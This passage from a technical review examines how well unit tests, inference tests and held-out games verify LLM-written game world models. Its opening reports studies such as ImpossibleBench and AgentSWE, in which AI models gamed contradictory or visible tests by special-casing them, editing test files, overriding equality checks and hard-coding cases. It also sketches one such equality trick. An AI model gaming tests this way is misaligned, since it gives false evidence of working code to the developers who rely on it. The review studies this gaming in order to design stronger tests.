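*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts deliberately. It changed tests to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring a prime-number checker to classify 7 as not prime, and told the models to follow the specification. Any pass therefore violated the specification. With one expected value changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software, but only 2.9% of short algorithmic problems. These rates include passes obtained in four ways: special-casing the test, editing the test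 file, redefining what counts as equal, and returning different answers on repeated calls. On the software tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special cases, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

An LLM that only returns a program can't edit the tests, but it could still use some of the other methods. Python lets an object define its own equality check, so a program could return a "state" that counts as equal to anything. Converting the output to plain text before comparing it would prevent this. No study has reported this trick in a code world model.

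By changing the prompt, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's pass rate on algorithmic problems with two contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification. For world models, recorded games should normally take precedence over the written rules because they show what really happened, but the same instruction would still be useful. If the LLM reports that a recorded game doesn't fit the rules, the developer learns that a rule is missing.

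More recent models still fit their work to visible cases, at least on harder tasks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to build or improve other AI agents. They found work tailored to the visible cases in 14 of 25 attempts to improve an agent's score and in 13 of 33 evaluable attempts to add features. They counted milder forms of tailoring as well as stored answers. In one task, for example, two of the agents sorted requests by keyword and applied instructions written for the categories they had seen. Eleven attempts to build an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on new ones. Only one of the eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases, so most of that drop must have other causes.

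The rates therefore run from zero to more than half, depending on what each study counted and how well the description explained the tests. None of the four studies covered code world models. The closest published example is the Bargaining program of Lehrach and colleagues, which contains a long list of possible deals that looks copied from the recorded games. If the real game can produce a deal that isn't on the list, the program has a gap that its tests cannot reveal, even though it passes all of them.

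## What a pass shows about hidden-state inference

A transition test has one right answer, the recorded next state. The inference function needs a different kind of test because several hidden states can fit what a player has seen. In a card game, a test that accepted only the opponent's actual card would often fail a good guess. Lehrach and colleagues therefore check whether the guess could have led to what the player saw.

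### How the test works

The inference function takes one player's observations and actions up to some point in a game and returns a full sequence of moves that might have led there, including the opponent's moves and chance moves such as the deal. The test replays this sequence through the program from the start of the game. The core of the printed test is shown below, shortened and with new variable names.

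```python
state = INITIAL_STATE
record = iter(player_record)        # pairs of (observation, own move)
seen, done = next(record)
for move in resample_history(player_record, player):
    if get_current_player(state) == player:
        self.assertEqual(get_observations(state)[player], seen)
        self.assertEqual(move, done)
        seen, done = next(record)
    state = apply_action(state, move)
```

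Each time the replay reaches the player's turn, the program's observation must equal the recorded one, and the guessed move must match the player's actual move. The replay must also use up the whole record and end on the player's turn. There is one test for every step at which the player acted, and inference accuracy is the share of these tests that pass.

The printed code compares an observation only if the player then makes a move in the replay, so it never compares the latest one, which the player is about to act on. At a player's first decision there is no earlier observation to compare, so the printed test would accept a history that deals the player the wrong card. This may only be an omission in print, since the paper's text describes a comparison at every step, and the code used in real games does compare the latest observation before it accepts a guess. One more assertion after the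 loop would add the missing comparison, and the argument below assumes it is there.

### From a passed test to a possible guess

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that once every test passes, each guessed history has a probability above zero, given what the player has seen and done.

1. The program's rule functions contain no randomness, so a history *h* fixes every state and every observation. Given *h*, the probability of the player's record is 1 if the replay reproduces it and 0 otherwise.
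2. By Bayes' rule, P(*h* | record) = P(record | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(record).
3. If *h* passes the test, P(record | *h*) is 1, so P(*h* | record) is above zero whenever P(*h*) is.
4. P(*h*) is the product of the probabilities of the moves in *h*. For the opponent, the paper assumes that all legal moves are equally likely, so every legal move has a probability above zero and every illegal move has probability zero. The same goes for chance, as long as the program lists only outcomes that can happen.
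5. If all the moves are legal, *h* is therefore in the support, and so is the state in which the replay ends.

The argument covers only one history, sampled once for one record. The function may still return impossible histories for records outside the tests, as some of the functions in the study did on new games.

A function that passed its tests may also return an impossible history the next time it runs on the same record, because it draws at random. If a fraction *q* of its draws are wrong, it passes *k* independent draws with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A function that is wrong 1% of the time passes 500 tests with probability 0.7%, and one that is wrong 0.1% of the time passes them with probability 61%. Refinement makes lucky passes more likely. If a search tries a hundred drafts that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 500 tests is 48%. A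 correct function passes on every draw, so a developer can run each test many times with different random seeds and treat any failure as a real error.

The program's own rules determine which hidden states count as possible. If its deck wrongly includes an ace, a guess that the opponent holds that ace passes the tests unless a recorded observation rules it out.

### Illegal moves can pass

Step 4 requires every guessed move to be legal, but the printed test never calls the legal-action function, so an illegal move makes the test fail only if it crashes the program or changes something the player observes.

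In the open-deck Bargaining program that Lehrach and colleagues print, the legal chance moves are a hard-coded list of deals, each giving the pool of goods and both players' private values. In almost every deal, the whole pool is worth exactly 10 to each player. The inference function doesn't use this list. It draws the opponent's value for each kind of good as a random whole number from 0 to 10. If the pool has two of each of the three kinds of good, the opponent's values must add up to 5, which happens in only 21 of the 1,331 possible draws. More than 98% of the guesses for such a pool therefore have probability zero under the program's own rules.

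All of these guesses pass the test, because the transition function accepts any deal written in the right format and the player never observes the opponent's values. The study's Bargaining programs scored 1.0 for inference accuracy, both in training and on new games.

The missing check is a single line, placed just before the program applies each move:

```python
self.assertIn(move, get_legal_actions(state))
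```

The new line would reject most of these guesses and push the LLM to choose from the listed deals. It could also reveal that the list is incomplete. If a recorded game began with an unlisted deal, and no listed deal had the same pool and the same values for the player, no legal history would fit the record and every inference function would fail.

Impossible guesses don't always ruin play. The planner earned an average of 8.9 points per game when it moved first in Bargaining, against Gemini's 3.3. The support claim still fails for the printed program, and the test score doesn't show this failure.

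### A possible guess can have the wrong probability

The planner needs guesses that are legal, fit the record, and come up in the right proportions, but the test doesn't check the proportions.

Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, illustrates the problem. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. If one player holds the queen and the opponent bets a chip, the pot grows to three, and the player can fold or pay one chip to call. Calling wins the three chips if the opponent has the jack and loses one if the opponent has the king.

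| Guesses for the opponent's card | Average value of calling, compared with folding | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always the king | −1 | Fold |
| Always the jack | +3 | Call |
| Each card half the time | +1 | Call |
| King five times in six | −1/3 | Fold |

All four inference functions pass, however often the tests run. Suppose this opponent always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in five. The two cards are equally likely before the bet, so the probability of a king after it is 1 / (1 + 1/5), or 5/6. Calling then loses a third of a chip on average. A planner with the even split still calls, because it estimates the call's value at +1. A planner that always guesses the king correctly folds, but only by luck, since it would also fold against an opponent who bluffed constantly.

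A better sampling algorithm wouldn't fix this, because Lehrach and colleagues assume that the opponent picks legal moves uniformly at random. Under that assumption, a bet is as likely with a jack as with a king, so the even split is the exact answer. They note that only the support of the assumed distribution matters to their method, which is true of the test but not of the planner, because the planner averages over the guesses. To get 5/6, the program would need a description of how the opponent plays, and the rules of poker don't contain one. Even an opponent who plays Kuhn poker perfectly bets kings three times as often as jacks, which makes calling with the queen worth exactly as much as folding.

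The function that always returns the king also never returns the jack. The test misses this because it checks that each guess is possible without checking that every possible state gets guessed. Aguilar Martín instead has the inference function return the full set of possible states and compares it with the true set, which requires a trusted implementation of the game. That test would catch the missing jack, but it doesn't check probabilities, and the planner still has to assign a weight to each state.

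Lehrach and colleagues argue that getting the support right is already informative, because few conceivable hidden states fit what a player has seen. I think this is right for games where the hidden facts come mostly from a shuffle, because dealing the unseen cards at random also gets the probabilities roughly right. The argument is weaker for poker and Bargaining, where the opponent's choices provide much of the evidence about the hidden state.

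### Guessing the state directly

The study also tried a simpler design, called hidden-state inference, in which the function returns a state without the moves that led to it. The test applies the observation function to that state and compares the result with the player's latest observation. Passing this test guarantees less than passing the test for a function that returns the moves.

The guess can contradict what the player saw earlier. In Quadranto, a game of catch on a four-by-four grid, each player sees their own square and the quadrant the opponent is in. Suppose the opponent was in the bottom right quadrant on the player's last turn and has since made one move into the top right. The opponent must now be in the lower row of the top right quadrant. A guess that places the opponent in the upper row still passes the test because it matches the latest observation, even though reaching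 that row would have taken at least two moves. In hidden-history inference, the replay must also reproduce the earlier observation, so no legal history can end in the upper row.

The inferred state may also be one that no game can reach. In a card game, it might put the same ace in both the opponent's hand and the draw pile. The player can't see either, so the observation still matches. Replaying a list of legal moves can't produce this state if the transition function deals each card only once.

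Scores from the two designs aren't comparable because the tests differ. For gin rummy, the functions that guessed states passed every inference test on the recorded games, while those that guessed histories passed 59% of theirs. The test for states was easier, so the higher score doesn't show that the state guesses were better.

It is unclear from the match results which kind of inference is better for planning. In Quadranto, the planner using hidden-history inference won 166 of 200 games against Gemini, compared with 95 using hidden-state inference. But against a planner using the true rules, it won 17 and lost 10 with hidden-history inference, and won 27 and lost 3 with hidden-state inference. In Hand of war, it did better with hidden-state inference against every opponent. Lehrach and colleagues used hidden-history inference for their main results.

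### Learning without the hidden states

Closed-deck learning can't use the ordinary transition tests because the record contains only one player's observations and actions. The only remaining test is whether a history guessed from those observations reproduces them.

Lehrach and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a neural network trained to turn its input into an internal representation and then rebuild the input from it. Here the inference function is the encoder, the guessed history is the internal representation, and the rule functions are the decoder. A second test plays the program's game with random legal moves and fails if the program crashes or the game doesn't end within 1,000 steps. The inference tests also include finished games, which the paper describes as testing the player's final reward. But the test code printed in the paper doesn't compare the reward with anything,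 so it would accept a program that rewarded the wrong player.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input by copying it into the latent code, and a world model could do the same. The inference function could pack the player's whole record into the first chance move, and the observation function could then read it out one step at a time. Every round trip would match, even if the program contained none of the game's rules. The random-play test wouldn't prevent this, because nothing requires the guessed moves to be among the legal moves that the test tries. The legality check described above would force the program to list each packed record as a legal deal, making it a lookup table that fails on new games.

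Nobody has reported such a program. Lehrach and colleagues rule out trivial solutions by relying on the LLM having read the rules and having to fill in the standard set of functions. This probably works well, but it depends on how LLMs write code, and the tests don't establish that. A failed test is also harder to interpret in closed-deck learning, because the fault may be in the guess or in the rules used to replay it.

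The paper adds that a history that passes gives a lower bound on how probable the program makes the player's observations. That probability is a sum over all histories, and a history that reproduces the observations contributes its own probability to the sum. So for a passing history *h*,

P(observations) ≥ P(*h*).

The paper prints the inequality the other way round but correctly calls the result a lower bound. In the Kuhn poker example with a random opponent, the player is dealt the queen and the opponent the king with probability 1/6, and the opponent then bets with probability 1/2. This history therefore has probability 1/12, as does the one in which the opponent holds the jack. Either history shows that the observations have a probability of at least 1/12, and their true probability is the sum of the two, 1/6.

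The bound is much looser in bigger games. If a program for Hand of war shuffles all sixteen cards before play, a player who has seen only their own three cards can't distinguish between 13! orders of the rest. The bound from a single history is then too low by a factor of about six billion. The bound is also zero if the history contains an illegal move. The refinement process relies on pass rates and the absence of crashes, not on the bound.

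### Transition tests can miss a wrong observation function

The round trip depends on the observation function. Lehrach and colleagues' open-deck transition tests also cover this function, but a suite that compares only states, legal moves and rewards never calls it.

Two games can have identical rules for moving and winning but hide different things from the players, so a record of full states and rewards can't reveal what is hidden. Aguilar Martín demonstrates this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, even after someone has played there. GPT-5.4 wrote one program from the full rules and another from rules that didn't mention the hidden square. The second prompt still required observation and inference functions.

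| Share of correct answers | Full rules | Mask left out |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Observations | 1.000 | 0.020 |
| Sets of possible hidden states | 1.000 | 0.180 |

The LLM could already reproduce the rules of tic-tac-toe, so the moves were right either way. Without the rule about the mask, it had no information that the centre was hidden. The round-trip test would have caught the mistake once someone had played in the centre, because the program would return a mark where the record had a masked square. A single trial with Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín designed for studying hidden information, gave the same pattern, with 1.000 on transitions and 0.000 on inference.

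A low observation score isn't always serious. In Kuhn poker, a program written by the smaller GPT-5.4 mini put the second player's card in a different position in the observation than the reference version did. Every observation for that player counted as wrong, but the planner played just as well. A developer who sees a low score should first check whether the observations differ from the reference in format or in information.

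### How to test the probabilities

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents POMDP Coder, a system in which an LLM writes probabilistic programs that sample starting states, transitions and observations. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting when part of the state is hidden and outcomes may be random. The system learns from ten human demonstrations and has access to the hidden states after each episode.

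But the system scores coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the program gives any probability above zero, and not the probabilities themselves. This is another test of support. It checks that what happened was possible under the program, whereas the round trip checks that a guess is compatible with what the player saw. In one of the paper's examples, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening points to the correct door 85% of the time. A program that sets this figure to 50% or 99% also gets full coverage.

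Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage favours programs that spread probability too widely. They tried measures of distance between distributions, but found that these led to more overfitting and gave the LLM less understandable feedback. They also have to estimate coverage by running the program repeatedly, so a rare outcome can look impossible if it never comes up in those runs.

A likelihood score would distinguish the tiger programs. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a program assigned to what happened, and with enough data it is highest for the program whose probabilities are right. Suppose 85 of 100 recorded listens point to the correct door. This record is about 550 billion times as likely under the program with 85% as under the program with 50%. The program with 99% scores slightly worse than the one with 50%, because it gives each of the 15 errors a probability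 of only 1%.

The same method works for inference functions if the record includes the hidden cards. A developer can run the function many times to estimate the probability it gives to each card, then score those probabilities against the card the opponent held. Against the opponent who bluffs one time in five, a function that gives the king a probability of 5/6 averages −0.45 per bet, while one that gives the king and jack equal probability averages −0.69. A function that always returns the king scores minus infinity once the opponent shows a jack.

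The result depends on who played the recorded games. Lehrach and colleagues learn from random play, in which a player is as likely to bet with a jack as with a king. A likelihood score on their records would therefore favour an even split between the two cards. To test whether the guesses suit a particular opponent, the developer needs games against that opponent or someone who plays similarly.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) scores programs using only the player's observations and actions. Its system, Pinductor, keeps a set of guessed states called particles, usually ten. It moves each particle forward with the program's transition function, predicts an observation from it, and gives the particle more weight the closer the prediction is to the recorded observation. Predictions that are close but not exact still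 count, because an LLM's observation function is usually deterministic and would otherwise give most real observations a probability of zero. The score is the average log-likelihood of the recorded observations under the weighted particles.

Six and colleagues point out that this score isn't the probability of the observations under the program. The difference matters for testing because the system weights the particles by an observation before it scores that same observation. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the left or right room, and the player's next observation reveals which. One program puts the key on the left half the time, and another does so 90% of the time. In both, the particles in the wrong room lose nearly all their weight before scoring, so the two programs get almost the same score as long as at least one particle starts in the correct room. When the key is on the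 right, the second program starts with no particle there about a third of the time, so the score does test the probabilities, but only weakly.

The score worked well for learning useful programs. Pinductor performed about as well as POMDP Coder on a set of small grid worlds, even though it had no access to the hidden states. On a block-stacking task, it succeeded in 60% of episodes, compared with 100% for POMDP Coder. Six and colleagues attribute part of that gap to one rule the demonstrations left undetermined, which is what the gripper does at the end of the row.

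*Simulation-based calibration* tests the inference function without real games. The developer simulates a game inside the program, records the hidden state, and gives the inference function only what the player would have seen. Over many simulations, the guessed states should follow the same distribution as the true ones. The usual version ranks each true value among a batch of guesses, but for a single card, comparing frequencies is enough.

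The developer has to make this comparison separately for each observation. Suppose the simulated opponent bets every king and one jack in five, and the inference function always returns an even split between king and jack. When the player holds the queen, the opponent has the king in half of all deals, so the overall frequencies match. In the games where the opponent bets, however, the opponent has the king 5/6 of the time, while the function still returns 1/2. The comparison also can't detect a mistake in the simulation itself. If the program wrongly assumes that the opponent bets at random, the even split matches the simulated games even after a bet.

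An *identity test* is a statistical test of whether samples come from a given distribution. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to √*n* / *ε*², where *n* is the number of possible outcomes and *ε* is the smallest difference worth detecting, measured as the largest gap between the probabilities that the true and given distributions assign to any event. With two cards and a gap as large as that between 1/2 and 5/6, about twenty revealed hands are enough to tell which probability is right, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way.

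Realistic games need far more samples. At the start of gin rummy, a player who has seen their own ten cards and the face-up card could be facing any of about 1.1 billion opposing hands. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about three million samples for that one observation, or about 23 million if the developer can only sample from the correct distribution and can't calculate it. Real games can't supply this many, because a player will hardly ever see the same ten cards twice. A test that needs fewer samples groups similar situations and checks one fact that affects the decision, such as how often an opponent who bets has the better hand. This brings *n* back down to two, but it misses any error that doesn't change the chosen fact.

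## Measuring accuracy on inputs the tests did not contain

A developer can test a program that passes all its unit tests by running it on games that were not used to write it. Lehrach and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they recorded 100 new games, choosing each player at random from two kinds, one that moves at random and one that runs a tree search using the true rules. They sampled 10,000 transitions from these games and never used them for refinement. A program's test accuracy is the share of these transitions it predicts correctly. Later, they measured its online accuracy, which is the share it predicts correctly of the transitions from the planner's matches against Gemini.

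The test games are new, and they also contain better play than the training games. If the two kinds of player are equally likely, three quarters of the test games include at least one player that searches, while the training games include none. In Bargaining, for example, when two of each of the three goods are on the table, a player can propose 27 different splits or accept the other side's offer, so a random player accepts on only about one turn in 28. Agreements are therefore much rarer in random games than in games between players trying to score points. If accuracy falls on the test games, either difference could be the cause, and the paper does not separate their effects.

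The figure of 10,000 also overstates how varied the test set is for short games. A hundred games of tic-tac-toe contain at most 900 moves, so most of the sample must be repeats.

### Accuracy in training, on new games and in matches

The first table covers the transition function and the other rule functions. For the games with hidden information, these programs come from open-deck learning.

| Transition accuracy | Training | Test | Online |
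|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect four | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalized chess | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Backgammon | 1.0 | 0.9993 | 1.0 |
| Quadranto | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leduc poker | 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Bargaining | 1.0 | 0.983 | 1.0 |
| Hand of war | 1.0 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Gin rummy | 0.782 | 0.746 | 0.904 |

The second table covers the inference function, which the study's main experiments had guess the hidden past moves.

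| Inference accuracy | Open deck: training | Test | Online | Closed deck: training | Test | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.971 | 0.966 |
| Quadranto | 1.0 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Bargaining | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.674 | 0.760 |
| Hand of war | 1.0 | 0.936 | 1.0 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Gin rummy | 0.586 | 0.538 | 0.968 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.540 |

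(The paper's text gives Gin rummy 84% in training and 79% on the test set for transitions, which doesn't match its own table. The figures here are the table's.)

When both players see everything, accuracy hardly changes on new inputs. Four of the five such games show no errors, and Backgammon shows about seven in 10,000. Among the games with hidden information, only Quadranto keeps a perfect transition score. Murphy (2026), one of the paper's authors, remarks in the slides *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* that overfitting "starts to be an issue" here, meaning that the programs fit the recorded games better than they fit the game itself. Closed-deck learning makes overfitting much worse. The Bargaining programs passed every inference test on the recorded games but failed about a third of the tests on new ones. The closed-deck programs for Hand of war are a different case,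 because their training accuracy was already below 1.0, so not all of them had passed their tests.

A fall of two percentage points can reflect a serious error. A program that predicts the wrong winner at the end of every 50-step game, but gets every other step right, still scores 98%.

The scores are also averages. The Backgammon score, 0.99932 before rounding, would mean 6.8 errors in 10,000 transitions. A single program can't make a fractional number of errors, so the score is presumably an average over the five programs the researchers generated per game. An average of 0.981 could come from five slightly faulty programs, or from four perfect ones and one that is wrong about a tenth of the time. A developer who plans to use one of the programs therefore needs that program's own score.

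Accuracy can also differ between batches of programs written for the same game. Lehrach and colleagues generated a second batch of open-deck Bargaining programs for their experiment with the simpler inference design, which guesses the state directly. These programs also had a transition accuracy of 1.0 in training, but scored 0.948 on the test set and 0.871 online, where the first batch had made no errors.

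### Why accuracy falls on new games

Some rules rarely come up in five games. In Hand of war, two randomly chosen cards tie about one time in five, so a second tie immediately after the first happens about once in 24 clashes. Five games contain at most 40 clashes, so the chance that the record has no double tie is roughly 18% or more. In that case, the LLM has to get the rule right from the text alone. Lehrach and colleagues suspect a similar problem in Gin rummy, where the scoring at the end has several stages that are hard to infer from a few games. They do not report which rules their Hand of war programs got wrong.

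The search also selects drafts for passing the tests, and as with the inference tests, trying many imperfect drafts makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The more drafts a system tries against a fixed set of tests, the weaker the evidence that a passing draft will be correct on new cases. The search for Hand of war, for example, made 144 LLM calls on average.

The study's figures fit this. In open-deck learning, the programs for Leduc poker and Quadranto needed four to six calls and lost at most 1.4 points on either kind of test, while the Hand of war programs lost 6.4 points on inference. In closed-deck learning, Leduc poker needed 9 calls and lost 3 points, and Bargaining needed 88 and lost 33. Quadranto fits less well, since it needed 99 calls and lost only 5 points. Harder games need more calls and also have more rules to get wrong, so the pattern doesn't prove that selection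 causes the drops in accuracy. Still, developers can treat a high number of calls as a warning, and it takes no extra work to get.

The tests in closed-deck learning also rule out fewer wrong programs. In Murphy's example, a game uses a four-sided die but the program rolls a six-sided one. Open-deck tests would catch this at the first roll, because the record lists four legal outcomes and the program lists six. Closed-deck tests have no such list. If the player sees every roll, the inference function can copy the rolls into its guess and pass every test, on new games as well as old ones. If some rolls are hidden, the function may guess that one of them was a five, and the test fails only when a later observation rules that out.

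A wrong program can keep its full score on new games if the new tests miss the same errors as the old ones. A likelihood score would reveal the error in the program's die, because the program gives each visible roll a probability of 1/6 when the true probability is 1/4.

### Why accuracy can be higher in real matches

In gin rummy, accuracy was higher in matches against Gemini than on the test set, the reverse of the usual order. With open-deck learning, transition accuracy rose from 0.75 on the test set to 0.90 in the matches, and inference accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.97. The programs scored higher without having improved, because every match ended in a forfeit, and abandoned games contain many deals and early draws but little or none of the complicated scoring. Gemini forfeited 199 of the 200 matches by failing to make a legal move, and the planner forfeited the other one. With closed-deck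 learning, inference accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.54, and all 200 matches again ended in a forfeit, 114 of them by the planner.

Games against a planner that followed the true rules exposed the faults. The planner using the open-deck programs forfeited 94% of these games.

Forfeits also make some of the perfect online scores less impressive. Gemini forfeited all 200 of its Backgammon matches and 189 of 200 at generalized chess, so the online score of 1.0 in those games may cover little beyond the openings. Nobody forfeited in tic-tac-toe or its generalized version, and Gemini forfeited only three matches of connect four, so those online scores cover whole games.

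Online accuracy therefore depends on who is playing and how long the games last. It measures how often the program is right in the situations that come up in play, which is the developer's most practical concern, but the result holds only for opponents like the one in the matches. The planner also uses the program under test to choose half of the moves, so the program's mistakes affect which situations appear in the sample.

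### What a fall does to the claim about support

A passed inference test shows that one guessed history could have produced what the player saw. When inference accuracy falls below 1.0, some guesses no longer have this property, and Lehrach and colleagues accept that such guesses may lie outside the support. They add that each guess is still a valid state of the program, because the program itself reached it by replaying the guessed moves. (This requires the guessed moves to be legal, which the printed test doesn't check.)

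Validity in this sense doesn't help a planner much. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the king, and the inference function returns a deal that gives the player the jack and the opponent the queen. The state is valid because a game could start with that deal. But it contradicts the card the player actually holds, so a search from that state evaluates moves for a jack instead of a king.

How much harm this does depends on how the failures are spread across positions. An inference accuracy of 0.674 could mean that in every position about a third of the guesses are impossible. The planner runs 1,000 simulations per move, so about 670 of them would still start from a possible guess. It could also mean that every guess is impossible in about a third of the positions, and all the simulations there would start from an impossible one. A developer can't tell which is true from one guess per position,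 but can by drawing a hundred guesses in each.

A program can score well on new games without guessing each possible deal as often as it should. Murphy mentions that some of the generated programs don't shuffle the cards, and such a program may still return a possible deal every time.

### Larger numbers and unseen branches

A new input can apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar values, or it can trigger a rule that had not come into play before. Results from OpenWorld, a framework for building code world models, show that programs can perform differently on the two. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on small worlds they had designed themselves. Several of them, including the lead author, work for Quome, whose public repository holds the code. In the "sprint" world, a software team has a backlog, some technical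 debt and some bugs. Shipping a feature adds one unit of debt, then adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs.

A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote the programs from the stated rules, without any recorded steps. The programs for three such worlds matched the true rules exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. The sprint program was also right on ten test cases designed to cover its branches, and it stayed right when the numbers in those cases were 10 and 100 times larger. A neural network trained on 10,000 recorded steps got five of the ten original cases right and none of the enlarged ones.

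The difference arises because a line of code that divides the debt by four works as well for 4,000 as for 4, while the network had only learned what happens in the range it was trained on. Ten cases in a world with three actions is a small test, but the explanation is convincing enough that a developer needn't worry much about larger values alone. The number of rules is a bigger concern. When Schwoebel and colleagues gave the same language model worlds with more interacting rules, accuracy fell from 1.00 with four rules to 0.53 with eight and 0.15 with sixteen.

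OpenWorld's acceptance test did not detect such errors. It accepts a program that has the right format, runs without crashing and satisfies general conditions that the developer declares, such as a count never going below zero. A second language model can also review the code. In one comparison, four language models wrote a total of 48 programs, and the test accepted all of them. The programs' average accuracy on the branch-covering cases ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the models, so the acceptance rate did not show which model wrote more accurate programs.

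Schwoebel and colleagues report that every program written by a model with 3 billion parameters passed the test, but none was exact on all branches. They also compared single attempts with a repair loop, using eight attempts each. Repair raised the number of programs that passed from five to eight, but the average accuracy of those that passed rose only from 0.62 to 0.65.

New runs can be a weak check too. Schwoebel and colleagues built a memorizer that finds the most similar of 10,000 recorded steps and copies its outcome. It reproduced all eight new runs perfectly but got only 30% of the branch-covering cases right. In a small world, new runs mostly revisit old situations, so a program can reproduce them from memory. The same could happen on the test set of Lehrach and colleagues in a game like tic-tac-toe, where every game begins from the same empty board.

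In OpenWorld, accuracy depended mostly on the written rules. When the language model had to infer the sprint rules from recorded steps alone, accuracy on the branch-covering cases dropped from 1.00 to 0.43, and was the same with the larger numbers. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.33, even though it reproduced about 90% of the recorded steps. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 didn't help. The sprint rules use a quarter of the debt, rounded down, which is zero until the debt reaches four. An agent acting at random removes debt about as often as it adds it, two units at a time, so the recorded steps rarely show this rule having an effect.

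Choosing more useful steps did help. In another experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues started with 108 candidate versions of the sprint rules and eliminated those that contradicted their observations. An agent that chose actions to separate the remaining candidates found the right version after 11.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for a random agent. For two of the five hidden rules, the random agent never found the right version within the budget.

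### Scores that are not measured on new cases

A published accuracy figure may be a training score under another name. The benchmark that Dainese and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with GIF-MCTS is one example. They measure a program on the same recorded transitions that guided its revisions:

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ (⅓[next state right] + ⅓[reward right] + ⅓[ending right])

Each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the record and 0 otherwise, *N* is the number of transitions, and "ending" means whether the episode is over. Because the formula gives partial credit, some bad programs get misleadingly high scores. In an environment where episodes seldom end, a program that always predicts "not over" scores about 0.33 without predicting any state correctly. GIF-MCTS with GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.91 on the environments with a fixed list of actions and 0.40 on those with continuous controls, so its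 programs for continuous controls may have predicted very few states correctly.

A program can also score high on the formula without ever predicting success. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the only reward comes at the end. A program that predicts every state correctly but never predicts a reward or an ending still scores 99.3%, but a planner can't use it to find the goal.

Dainese and colleagues also checked the programs independently by running a planner with each one in the real environment. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment, GPT-4 Turbo's programs scored 0.81 and 0.26 on the two groups, below their accuracy in both cases. In a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a game that requires the player to consult a manual, a program with an accuracy of 0.71 scored 0.31, and another with an accuracy of 0.64 did slightly worse than random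 play. Only the program with an accuracy of 1.00 matched planning with the true environment. Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to episode endings, especially successful ones, which are rare in the recorded data. To include some, they had taken half of the ten recorded episodes for most environments from play above a minimum score.

Serapio and colleagues avoided the problem of reused tests because they did not revise their programs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on 23 games and had it write 25 programs for each of seven others. GPT-4o, a larger and now old model, did the same without the training. The results for the same programs differed widely across four groups of checks.

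| What the checks cover | Trained small model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles and has the required functions | 86% | 98% |
| Random play breaks no general property of games | 75% | 85% |
| The program follows short scenarios based on the rules | 14% | 34% |
| Guessed histories match what the player saw | 5% | 14% |

The first two groups of tests require no knowledge of the particular game. They check, for example, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that a finished game has no legal moves. A correct program for a different game would pass most of them. For Gin rummy, GPT-4o's programs scored 100% and 80% on these two groups and 0% on the scenarios.

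A language model wrote the scenarios and may have got some wrong, which would make the scenario scores less reliable. The scores on guessed histories were low because the small model often wrote code that returned something trivial, such as the last action, with a comment that the function was too hard.

### The same fall in ordinary code

Programmers encountered this problem with AI-written code before anyone tested code world models this way. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was for years the standard measure of how well language models write code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests, and used it to give HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88% to 76%, so about one in seven of the solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong. Some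 of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

Larger tasks show the same effect. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined accepted repairs to real software by running the projects' full test suites and generating new tests that compared each repair with the developers' own. They estimated that the official success rates were about six percentage points too high. Success rates can fall much further when the new tests combine features that the old ones checked separately, as in *SpecBench*.

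These percentages can't be compared directly with those for code world models, because EvalPlus counts a solution as wrong if it fails a single test, while Lehrach and colleagues report the average share of tests passed. With an average transition accuracy of 0.981, one of the five Hand of war programs could be wrong under EvalPlus's stricter count, or all five could be.

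## How many unseen games it takes to bound the error

Suppose a developer finishes a program, records 100 new games, and finds no error in any of them. Let *p* be the probability that another game of the same kind would expose an error. One game comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent games all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−*pN*</sup>. If *p* were larger than ln(1/*δ*)/*N*, the program would have had less than a *δ* chance of passing. This gives the held-out bound. With confidence 1 − *δ*,

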